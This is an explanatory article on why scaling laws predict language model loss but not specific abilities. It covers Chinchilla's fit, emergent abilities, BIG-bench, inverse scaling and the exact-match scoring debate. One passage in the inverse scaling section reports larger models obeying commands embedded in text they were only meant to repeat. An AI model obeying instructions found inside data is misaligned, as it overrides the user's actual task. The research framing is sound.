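# Why scaling laws predict a language model's loss but not its abilities

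## What do scaling laws predict, and what do they leave open?

A large language model is a computer program that reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. As developers train larger models on more text, the predictions improve so regularly that researchers can describe the improvement with a formula, called a scaling law. The formula does not directly predict how well a model will do the tasks people usually want it for, such as adding numbers, passing exams or writing software.

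### How a language model learns from text

A token is a piece of text, such as a whole word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a tokenizer with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which produced about 1.4 tokens per word of their web text.

The model is a very large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, start out random. In training, a computer runs the model on text whose next token is already known, checks the probability the model gave that token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to raise it. Nobody writes in facts or rules of grammar. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that programmers specify the general learning algorithm but not how the network should reach a result.

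Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, go into making the prediction, and the other four go into working out how to adjust the parameters. Chinchilla, which the company DeepMind trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022, has 70 billion parameters, so its training took about 5.9 × 10^23 operations.

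The classic scaling laws concern only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token. The resulting model is called a base model. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes this stage as training a predictor on a very large corpus, and most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that results. All later training is called post-training, which includes practice on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs. According to *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026), pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets it access that knowledge.

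### Loss and perplexity

Researchers measure how well a model predicts the next token with the cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss. They take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results. A lower loss is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

Suppose a model reads a text of three tokens and gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, 0.77, is the loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Here it is 2.15, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens. A model that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,257 would have a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of 10.8. Either number can be computed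 from the other, so it doesn't matter which one a developer publishes. Many call the loss "log-perplexity".

A model's loss depends heavily on the text the developer measures it on. Program code, legal prose and chat logs are not equally predictable, so the same model has a different loss on each. Kaplan and colleagues trained models on web pages and tested them on books and Wikipedia as well. The loss improved in parallel on all of them, with a roughly constant offset between one kind of text and another, so they could compare the trends across texts but not the levels.

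A second problem is that loss depends on the tokenizer. In the three-token example, the model gave the whole text a probability of 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.1. Suppose another model, whose tokenizer splits the same text into two longer tokens, also gives it a probability of 0.1. The two models predicted the text equally well, but the first has a loss of 0.77 and the second 1.15, because the same total is divided by fewer tokens in the second. One remedy is to divide by the number of bytes in the text instead, which corrects for the tokenizer but not for the choice of text.

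In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its base models, all measured on one fixed dataset from its own codebase (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Using one dataset holds the text constant, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, records a concern that the figures may not correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o.

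### The law itself

The most widely used form of the scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E, A, B, a and b are constants that researchers estimate by fitting the formula to the losses of finished training runs. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since no one can be certain how a sentence will continue. A/N^a is the penalty for limited model size, and B/D^b is the penalty for limited training text. The exponents a and b determine how fast these penalties shrink as N and D grow.

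In the fit by Hoffmann and colleagues, E is 1.69, A is 406.4, B is 410.7, a is 0.34 and b is 0.28. With these values, doubling the size of the model reduces the size penalty by about 21%, and doubling the text reduces the data penalty by about 18%, while E stays the same. Returns diminish, but a developer can calculate them in advance. For example, using ten times the compute, divided in the best way between size and text, reduces the part of the loss above E by about 30%.

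Kaplan and colleagues had found the basic pattern two years earlier. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (not counting those that encode the vocabulary) on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law in model size, data and compute, which means that multiplying any one of them by a fixed factor shrank the loss by a fixed factor, as long as neither of the other two was the bottleneck. Doubling the number of parameters reduced the loss by 5%. The shape of the network hardly mattered, and a wide network with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48. Their formulas had no floor like E, though Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the curves would eventually have to level off because natural language is never wholly predictable.

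Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens to find out how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text. Earlier work by Kaplan and colleagues implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and text should grow in equal proportion, by a factor of about 3.2 each. Part of the disagreement came from the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the adjustments to the parameters shrink during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule length for all their models and measured losses partway through. A run stopped halfway through a long schedule does worse than a run planned to end at that point, so their method made training on less text look less effective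 than it was.

Chinchilla tested the prediction with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, but it was a quarter of the size and was trained on more than four times as much text. It beat Gopher on nearly everything that Hoffmann and colleagues measured. This was an extrapolation, since one of their three estimation methods relied on training budgets no larger than 3 × 10^21 operations, and Gopher's was almost two hundred times that. They acknowledge that they compared only two large models and tested nothing at intermediate scales. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the original fit, reports that other groups have since replicated the equal split, though the best ratio of text to parameters seems to depend on the quality of the data.

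An extrapolated loss deserves quite a lot of trust if the runs behind it were done carefully. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted the same formula to models of only 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how hard they searched for good training settings, such as the learning rate. No law was visible when they tried 4 settings at each scale, but with 256 the law was accurate enough to carry over to a model of 268 million parameters. So a scaling law describes well-tuned training runs, and careless small experiments can miss it. Lourie and colleagues warn that even with careful tuning, small errors compound as the extrapolation gets longer.

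The constants also depend on the dataset and tokenizer. Kaplan and colleagues guessed, very tentatively, that the loss might stop falling near 1.7, which is close to the fitted E of 1.69. The match may well be a coincidence, because the two groups used different text and tokenizers.

### What an average can hide

The loss is an average over every token in a test text, and most tokens have little to do with any skill people care about. Many are commas, common words and the second halves of names.

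Suppose that one token in 100,000 is like the last digit of a long multiplication, which a model can predict well only if it has a particular skill. A small model has a loss of 5 on those tokens, so it gives the correct token a probability of under 1%. A larger model has a loss of 0.1, a probability of about 90%. By any ordinary standard, the larger model has learned to do something the smaller one could not, but this improvement lowers the average loss over all tokens by only 4.9 divided by 100,000, or about 0.00005.

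No one would notice such a small change in the average loss. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that two training runs that differ only in their random starting point can end up about 0.02 apart in loss, some 400 times the size of this change. A developer who knew in advance which tokens to watch could see the change by measuring the loss on those tokens alone. But the developer would have to guess which skill will appear, and a scaling law for the average loss doesn't help with that.

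The average loss can also fall a lot without the model gaining any new skill, since it may have become slightly better at guessing common words, which make up much of the text. Kaplan and colleagues already recognized this difficulty in their closing discussion. They compared the loss to the growth of an economy, which is smooth overall but doesn't reveal the particular inventions behind it, and said it would be important to find out whether lower loss brings better performance on tasks.

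### How researchers test for abilities

Researchers measure a model's abilities with a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. One of the best known, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from astronomy to law. Its score is accuracy, the share of questions that a model gets right. Each question has four options, so random guessing would get 25%, the benchmark's chance level. A score of 27% is therefore almost no evidence of ability.

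A base model only continues text, so researchers have to set up a question so that the natural continuation is an answer. They usually use a few-shot prompt, which places a handful of solved examples before the real question. These examples can change the model's score without changing its parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues tested Chinchilla on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, and it scored 43.6% with no examples, 58.5% with five and 66.7% with ten. The score varied by 23 points with the prompt, although the model and its pretraining loss stayed the same.

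When a model has to write out its own answers, they are often scored by exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right. For example, 512 + 349 is 861, and a model that answers 862 gets zero, the same as one that writes nonsense. Random guessing also scores close to zero under this rule. Researchers disagree about how much of the apparent jumps in ability is due to this all-or-nothing scoring.

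Chinchilla and Gopher have similar predicted losses but clearly different benchmark scores. Given their sizes and amounts of training data, the fitted formula predicts losses of about 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher. On MMLU, with five examples in the prompt, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. The formula can't convert the difference in loss into a difference in accuracy. It also couldn't have predicted that Chinchilla would do better in 51 of the 57 subjects, the same in two, and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Forecasts of MMLU scores made by other means were also inaccurate. In 2021, a group of 73 forecasters predicted, on average, that the best score in June 2023 would be 63.4%, which Chinchilla exceeded more than a year before that date.

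### Three meanings of "emergent"

Much of the debate about surprising abilities depends on the meaning of "emergent", a word people use in at least three ways. CSET traces the term to the study of complex systems such as ant colonies and markets, where the behaviour of the whole is hard to work out from the parts. In this sense, an ability is emergent if nobody explicitly designed it. That covers practically everything a language model can do, including spelling, so it doesn't distinguish surprising abilities from ordinary ones.

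Around 2021 and 2022, researchers began to use "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly as models grow and for abilities that cannot be predicted from smaller models, often without separating the two. The 2022 paper that made the term popular catalogued examples and defined an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. As CSET points out, this definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, though both were plainly part of the intended meaning.

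An ability can appear suddenly and still be predictable. Ice, for example, melts abruptly at a known temperature. Similarly, if an ability always appeared abruptly at the same loss, researchers could predict it once they had seen it happen. A score can also rise gradually and still exceed every extrapolation. Predictability depends, too, on who is forecasting and what tools they have. Even if nobody foresaw an ability, a better method or a more sensitive test might have revealed it in advance. Unpredictability is a more serious safety problem than suddenness, because developers could prepare far more easily for a sudden ability to break into computer systems if they knew roughly when to expect it.

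Researchers can forecast a model's loss before training it, using its size and the amount of text it will train on. The forecast does not show which tasks the model will be able to do that smaller models could not.

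## Which abilities seemed to appear suddenly?

Arithmetic is the best-known early example. In 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, and seven smaller versions with between 125 million and 13 billion. OpenAI trained all eight on the same number of tokens, so researchers could compare them by size.

### GPT-3's arithmetic

OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) tested versions of GPT-3 on 2,000 random arithmetic problems of each type, with solved examples in the prompt and answers scored by exact match. The full GPT-3 solved 80.2% of three-digit additions and 94.2% of three-digit subtractions, while the 13-billion-parameter version solved fewer than 10% of either. The full model solved only about a quarter of four-digit problems and about a tenth of five-digit ones.

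To check whether GPT-3 had memorized sums from the web, the researchers searched its training text for the three-digit problems in their test. They found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3's mistakes also looked like calculation errors, such as forgetting to carry a 1.

Not every skill followed this pattern. The same models generally improved smoothly with size at unscrambling words, and none of them could restore a word spelled backwards.

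### Smooth loss, abrupt tasks

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, another AI company, compared such results with the scaling laws in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They were concerned that a predictable loss justifies the expense of training a larger model, but that the model might have harmful abilities that no smaller model had.

"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" gives three examples of abilities that seemed to appear suddenly. In three-digit addition, GPT-3 models with under 6 billion parameters scored below 1%, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 8%, and the largest scored 80%. On MMLU, Gopher models with a few billion parameters scored under 30%, close to chance, while the largest scored 60%. The third example, program writing by a series of Google models, is weaker. The share of programs that worked rose from 6%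 to 13% when model size doubled, after very little improvement over the previous hundredfold increase.

Ganguli and colleagues compared a single task to daily weather, which is harder to forecast than a seasonal average. The comparison shows how an average can change smoothly while single tasks change abruptly. It doesn't explain the jumps, because a day's weather fluctuates around its average, whereas GPT-3 went from getting almost no additions right to getting most of them right. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear when or why such jumps happen.

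### How BIG-bench measured a breakthrough

A much larger survey of tasks, BIG-bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark), followed in 2022. For it, 450 researchers contributed 204 tasks, many of them designed to be too hard for the models of the time. One task is to name the film represented by a row of emojis. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (2023), the simplest models produced nonsense, models of medium complexity guessed *The Emoji Movie*, and the most complex model correctly answered *Finding Nemo*.

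BIG-bench has a formula for how abruptly a score rises, which Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) also use in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*:

breakthroughness = (highest score − lowest score) / typical step

A step is the change in score from one model to the next larger one, and the typical step is the square root of the median squared step. The result is negative if the model with the highest score is smaller than the model with the lowest score.

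Suppose six models score 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 55%. The total rise is 54 points and the median step is 1, so the breakthroughness is 54 divided by 1, or 54. If they score 5, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 55% instead, the rise is 50 and the median step is 10, so the breakthroughness is 5. A companion measure, linearity, uses the mean of the squared steps instead of the median, so one huge step lowers it. It is about 2.4 for the first group and 5 for the second. Neither measure accounts for how much the models differ in size, so the step from GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter version to the full model, a thirteenfold increase, counts the same as a doubling.

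Most tasks improved smoothly or not at all. Quanta Magazine put the share with breakthroughs at about 5%. According to *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), by a contributor to BIG-bench, tasks that relied on knowledge or memory tended to improve gradually, while breakthroughs came on tasks with several steps or with brittle scoring, where a small error loses all the credit. For example, performance improved gradually on factual questions drawn from the database Wikidata and abruptly on a set of arithmetic problems.

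The format of a task mattered too. When the researchers turned the emoji film task into a multiple-choice test, scores rose more gradually. A group at Stanford University later argued that many jumps come from how the answers are scored.

Breakthroughs were also fairly predictable when results from similar experiments were available. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, trained a small network on BIG-bench records to predict missing scores. Its predictions explained 94% of the variance on emergent tasks and 95% on the others. But its training records included the same tasks with other models or other numbers of examples in the prompt, so it was mostly filling gaps between known results. A developer about to train the largest model yet has no such nearby results to work from.

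### The catalogue of emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected cases from BIG-bench and elsewhere. Their popular definition of "emergent" doesn't mention suddenness, but in practice they looked for performance curves that stay near chance level up to some scale and then rise well above it. They plotted eight of these curves, using five model families: GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and Google's LaMDA and PaLM. The largest PaLM model has 540 billion parameters and took about eight times as much compute to train as GPT-3.

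GPT-3 models scored near zero on BIG-bench's arithmetic problems, which include three-digit addition and two-digit multiplication, until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 training operations. LaMDA models stayed near zero until they reached 68 billion parameters and about 10^23 operations, roughly five times the compute.

Another example is Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla stayed at chance even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected the cause was that it reads text only from left to right, and they suggested building a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Then the largest PaLM model, trained with 2.5 × 10^24 operations, rose above chance even though it also reads only from left to right, which showed that this design did not prevent a model from doing the task.

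Wei and colleagues also sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand. They judged 67 to be emergent, 25 starting with GPT-3 or LaMDA and 42 with PaLM. Another 58 improved smoothly, no model beat chance on 45, and the remaining 40 fitted none of these groups. They classed about a third of the tasks as emergent, far more than Quanta's 5%, probably because they counted any task on which performance stayed flat and then clearly rose. They conceded that "near-random" is a subjective standard.

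They found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent, so the subject of a new task gave little basis for guessing whether performance would jump. Analogies, social reasoning and truthfulness had high shares of emergent tasks. Arithmetic and mathematics had low shares, although the first famous example of emergence was in arithmetic. Even similar tasks differed: matching Swahili proverbs to English ones was emergent, while matching Swedish proverbs to German ones improved smoothly.

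### Abilities that depend on the prompt

The catalogue also includes 13 techniques, such as ways of prompting or further training a model, that have no effect or worsen performance until the model is large enough. The most influential is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the solved examples in the prompt show intermediate steps and the model writes out its steps before answering. This method improved LaMDA's results on mathematical word problems only when the model had about 68 billion parameters.

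Training models to follow written instructions showed a similar pattern. In an early experiment, it made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks, and it helped only once models reached about 68 billion. The scale at which a technique starts to work varies widely, however. Training models to write intermediate results on a "scratchpad" helped with eight-digit addition in models with as few as 40 million parameters.

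These cases make a low score harder to interpret, because a model may fail a word problem when it must answer at once but solve it when it can work in steps. Anyone who tested the large LaMDA models before chain-of-thought prompting was invented would have underestimated them, and could not have discovered the error by plotting scores under the old prompt.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

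A model's score on a task can also fall as its loss falls. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find such tasks. The organizers tested submissions on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind that spanned five orders of magnitude in compute, and gave prizes to 11 of the 99 entries. The winning tasks were easy for people, who agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time. None won the larger prizes, partly because it wasn't clear enough that failing at many of them would matter in the real world.

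In one task, the model must give a famous saying with a changed ending, and larger models were more likely to give the familiar ending. In another, it must choose which of two things a beagle is *not*, a dog or a pigeon. Small models guess, while larger ones tend to choose the dog, as if the "not" were missing. In a third, it must judge whether a bet was wise, after reading examples in which every wise bet happened to win. Larger models learned to judge by the outcome instead of the odds.

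McKenzie and colleagues attribute these failures to four causes: memorized text that overrides instructions, imitation of human mistakes, an easier task that resembles the real one, and examples that suggest the wrong rule. The evidence is weaker for imitation, which only one winning task illustrates. That task tests a form of logical inference, and accuracy fell from near 100% in small models to near 0% in large ones. But the correct answer was always "Yes", so the small models may have scored well because they tended to answer "Yes", not because they could make the inference.

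Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) then tested the 11 tasks on PaLM in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*. The largest version of PaLM used about five times the compute of any model in the contest. As the models grew, scores kept falling on only four tasks. On six they fell and then rose again, and on one they rose throughout. They speculate that a medium-sized model has learned to do an easier task, such as linking beagles to dogs, and only a larger one can ignore it and do the real task. Adding one solved example to the prompt stopped the decline on the four tasks where scores had kept falling.

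McKenzie and colleagues note that even after the upturn, larger PaLM models did worse than small ones on three of the six U-shaped tasks, including the famous sayings and the negated questions. GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, scored 100% on the betting task, where its predecessors' scores had declined, but it scored below chance on the sayings.

An improving trend can also reverse. In one contest task, the model must repeat or capitalize sentences and ignore any commands inside them. Models improved up to about 10^21 operations and then got worse, because they became better at following instructions and began to follow the commands in the sentences.

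Inverse scaling still occurs in newer models. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) found it in a minority of comparisons between models that handle both images and text. When the models reasoned step by step, the effect persisted in 96 of 375 cases and reversed in 101. In *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), more capable models forecast better by one standard scoring rule but worse by another, on the same outputs. The decline under the second rule had not reversed even in the most advanced models tested.

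### What the curves can show

Each point on these curves is a separate model, and each family has only a few large ones because they are so expensive. The table shows how far apart in size and compute the models on either side of a jump were, using figures from Wei, Tay and colleagues.

| Task | Family | Last size near chance | First size above it | Increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 1.9 times |
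| Arithmetic | LaMDA | 29 billion | 69 billion | 5 times |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 62 billion | 540 billion | 9 times |
| MMLU | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 175 billion | 14 times |
| MMLU | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 280 billion | 43 times |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 7.1 billion | 70 billion | 66 times |

The MMLU results are poor evidence of a sudden jump. There was no Gopher model to test within that 43-fold gap, so the plot would look the same even if the score had climbed steadily. LaMDA's arithmetic results are more convincing because the family has 13 sizes, and the score stayed close to zero for several orders of magnitude before rising within a fivefold increase in compute.

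Chance may also affect where a jump appears, since researchers usually train only one model of each size. Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to count and add, hundreds of times at each size, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. A series with one run per size could therefore look smooth or abrupt, depending on which group each run happened to fall into. It is uncertain whether the same happens when companies train very large models from scratch, because nobody can afford hundreds of such runs.

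Some of the tests were also small. One of the emergent BIG-bench tasks, on logical arguments, has only 32 questions, so each is worth about three percentage points.

These curves show only that, with a particular prompt and scoring rule, the small models in a family failed a task and a large one succeeded. Someone who ran the same test on the small models alone would have missed the ability.

### Why a parameter count is not the threshold

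Many abilities that seemed from their curves to need, say, 100 billion parameters soon appeared in smaller models. Wei, Tay and colleagues list 14 BIG-bench tasks, including the emoji films and a set of reading-comprehension questions, on which the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models scored near chance but a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did not. That PaLM model also used slightly less compute than GPT-3 and about half as much as LaMDA. Wei, Tay and colleagues suggest that the cause may be better training data, with more code and more languages than LaMDA's, or design changes such as splitting numbers into single digits. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time, because it would cost too much.

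The apparent size threshold for instruction following also fell. The ability had seemed to need 68 billion parameters, but another group soon produced similar behaviour in an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture.

An ability can even appear without a change in the model's size. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) reports that after a little more training with a different objective, the largest PaLM model's score on a BIG-bench task about following directions rose from 55.3% to 67.0%. The task has two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. Wei, Tay and colleagues had listed it among the tasks on which no model beat chance.

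Researchers can compare models by how well they predict text instead of by size. This measure reflects the quality of the training as well as the size. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) compared models this way on 18 BIG-bench tasks. On the six that showed breakthroughs, accuracy climbed steeply once perplexity on a fixed set of text fell below 8. On the other 12, accuracy rose gradually.

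## Can the way a task is scored create a jump?

If a score gives credit only when every part of an answer is right, a model can improve steadily while its score stays at zero. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that this accounts for many of the reported jumps. Wei and colleagues had already warned in their 2022 catalogue that exact-match scoring might make many small improvements look like a sudden one. Schaeffer and his colleagues expressed the idea as a formula and tested predictions drawn from it.

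### How a smooth improvement becomes an abrupt score

Suppose the correct answer to a question is ten tokens long, and a model gets each token right with probability p. If the tokens are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is p^10. This is 11% when p is 0.80, 35% when p is 0.90, 60% when p is 0.95 and 90% when p is 0.99. Over that range, p rises by about a quarter, while the exact-match score, which counts only fully correct answers, rises more than eightfold.

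For an answer of L tokens the chance is about p^L. Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to scaling laws by assuming that the loss on each answer token follows a power law in the number of parameters, N:

loss per token = (N/c)^α

p = exp(−loss per token)

exact match ≈ p^L = exp(−L × loss per token)

Here c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. The power law is only an illustration, and any smoothly falling loss would also work. The table applies the formulas to an invented family of models whose loss on the answer tokens falls to a third with every tenfold increase in size.

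| Parameters | Loss per token | Chance that one token is right | Wrong tokens in an answer of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.00 | 14% | 8.6 | about 0% |
| 1 billion | 0.67 | 51% | 4.9 | 0.1% |
| 10 billion | 0.22 | 80% | 2.0 | 11% |
| 100 billion | 0.07 | 93% | 0.7 | 48% |
| 1 trillion | 0.02 | 98% | 0.2 | 78% |

The number of wrong tokens drops steadily from the first row. The second-smallest model gets more than three times as many tokens right as the smallest, but their exact-match scores are almost the same, so someone who saw only those scores would conclude that size made no difference.

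Longer answers make this worse. Researchers usually plot model size on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step multiplies the number of parameters by the same factor. On such an axis, a longer answer moves the curve to the right without making it steeper, so more of the small models sit on the flat part near zero. Brando Miranda, one of the three researchers, pointed out in an AIhub interview, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), that even a one-token answer has the same kind of curve.

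All-or-nothing scoring doesn't turn every smooth fall in loss into a steep rise in score. GPT-3's score on three-digit addition went from 8% with 13 billion parameters to 80% with 175 billion. By the formula, the loss summed over the whole answer must have fallen from about 2.5 to about 0.2, or by 91%. Under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, the same increase in parameters lowers the average loss on ordinary text by only about 18%. The comparison is rough, because a model that always writes its most probable token can improve faster than the formula allows. But it suggests that GPT-3's loss on addition fell much faster than its average loss, and the scoring rule doesn't explain why.

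### When the tokens are not independent

The formula assumes that a model is equally likely to get each token of an answer wrong, and that an error on one token doesn't change the chance of an error on another. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption is false. They say in a footnote that the second, independence, "is not true" either, but that the results still look like the published jumps.

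The assumption that mistakes are independent matters a great deal. Under it, a model that gets 90% of its tokens right in ten-token answers gets 35% of answers wholly right. If its mistakes instead cluster, so that it answers nine questions in ten perfectly and gets every token wrong on the tenth, its exact-match score is 90%. When mistakes cluster this way, exact match rises in step with the share of correct tokens, and the scoring creates no jump. At the other extreme, a model that makes exactly one mistake in every answer also gets 90% of its tokens right, but its exact-match score is zero.

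Real mistakes probably cluster to some extent, because some sums are harder than others and a wrong token makes later ones more likely to be wrong. Clustering lifts the scores of weak models above p^L, so the curve is gentler than the formula predicts.

Tokens also differ in difficulty. Suppose the model always gets nine of the ten tokens right but gets the tenth right only one time in ten. The average p is 0.91, so the formula predicts a score of 39%, but the true score is 10%. The score equals the model's accuracy on the tenth token, so a jump in the score must come from a sudden improvement on that token, not from the length of the answer.

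### Thresholds in multiple-choice questions

Wei and colleagues called the lack of partial credit an incomplete explanation at best, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the model only picks an option. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that the usual score for these tasks also has a threshold. A model gets full credit if it gives the correct option the highest probability, and no credit otherwise.

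Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 30% and the three wrong ones 31%, 20% and 19%. It scores zero because a wrong option has the highest probability. A slightly larger model gives the correct option 32% and the others 30%, 20% and 18%, so it scores one. The Brier score, a continuous alternative, is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the rest), so lower is better. The small model's Brier score is 0.66 and the larger one's is 0.62.

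Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle quickly goes from almost zero to almost certain.

But a benchmark has many thresholds. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on deep-learning theory, defines a benchmark score as the probability that a continuous hidden quantity exceeds a threshold.

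If the questions differ widely in difficulty, they reach the threshold at different model sizes, and the average score rises gradually. Under the definition in *From Approximation to Emergence*, the score therefore rises abruptly only when many questions reach the threshold at about the same scale.

### Small test sets

A model that sometimes succeeds at a task can still score zero on a test of it. If a model has a probability p of 0.5 of getting each token right, it gets a ten-token answer right about once in 1,000 tries. The chance that it gets every question wrong is about 90% on a test of 100 questions, 37% on 1,000, and 5% on 3,000. With 100 questions, the smallest possible score above zero is 1%, a limit that Schaeffer and colleagues call the test's resolution.

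They add that developers train few large models, which leaves wide gaps between the points at that end of the plot. Small test sets also make the scores of smaller models look flat, because they can miss rare successes. A larger test helps with this second problem. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) also addresses it, by letting a model attempt each question repeatedly until it succeeds.

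Small test sets explain some BIG-bench results well, such as those on the task with 32 questions, where a model with a true success rate of 2% would score zero about half the time. They explain less about GPT-3's arithmetic, because OpenAI used 2,000 problems of each type. With that many problems, a model with a true success rate of one in 1,000 would get at least one right 86% of the time. The scale of the plot obscures more of the improvement in arithmetic than the size of the test does, because a hundredfold rise from 0.01% to 1% looks like a flat line on an axis that runs from 0 to 100%.

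### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

The first experiment used the four models in the GPT-3 family that OpenAI then offered to the public, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues tested them on multiplying pairs of two-digit numbers and adding pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. They scored the same outputs both by exact match and by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens you would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer.

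As the models grew, their exact-match scores jumped on problems with four- or five-digit answers, while their edit-distance scores improved smoothly. When the researchers generated more test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match, and scores rose smoothly with model size. The effect of answer length also fitted the formula, as each extra digit multiplied the exact-match score by a roughly constant factor and increased the edit distance by a roughly constant amount.

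Since the outputs were identical, the difference in shape can only have come from the scoring. That is strong evidence that exact match made the improvement look more abrupt than it was. The evidence that the improvement was smooth is weaker, because it rests on four models, and almost any curve that rises through four points could pass for smooth. The two largest models differ 26-fold in size, and the four don't include the 13-billion-parameter version, where GPT-3's addition had first begun to improve.

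Edit distance is also an odd measure of arithmetic. If the correct sum is 1,000, the answer 999 is off by one but has no digit in common with it, while 9,000 is off by 8,000 but has only one wrong digit. A model can also earn partial credit by learning that the answer should have four digits, or by adding only the last digits of the two numbers. Some of the smooth improvement may therefore reflect skills that are easier than addition. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues more generally that how a metric relates to mastery of the task matters as well as its mathematical form.

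### Which BIG-bench scores show jumps

Other companies' models were private, so Schaeffer and colleagues used published BIG-bench results. They reasoned that if a jump is a real property of a model and a task, it should appear under every reasonable metric. Using BIG-bench's breakthroughness formula, they found possible jumps under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. Because that formula gives only a rough indication, they also used a list of emergent tasks labelled by hand by Jason Wei, first author of the 2022 catalogue. The jumps on that list appeared under four metrics, and more than 92% of them were under exact match or multiple-choice accuracy.

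The 92% has to be compared with the share of BIG-bench tasks that use those two metrics. If contributors chose them for most tasks, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. The formula can also understate a jump when there are few models. If four models score 5, 10, 20 and 90%, the total rise is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the result is only 8.5, even though the last model's score is more than four times the one before.

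Schaeffer and colleagues also examined Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs BIG-bench had published. They took the tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. This is better evidence than the count of metrics because it holds the models and tasks constant.

Wei and colleagues had made a similar comparison a year earlier, with mixed results. On six tasks where LaMDA's scores jumped, the smaller models had already been improving. Up to 27 billion parameters, their loss on the correct answers fell with size while their accuracy or exact-match scores stayed near chance. But on three tasks that require written answers, every metric BIG-bench provided jumped at the same scale, including some that give partial credit.

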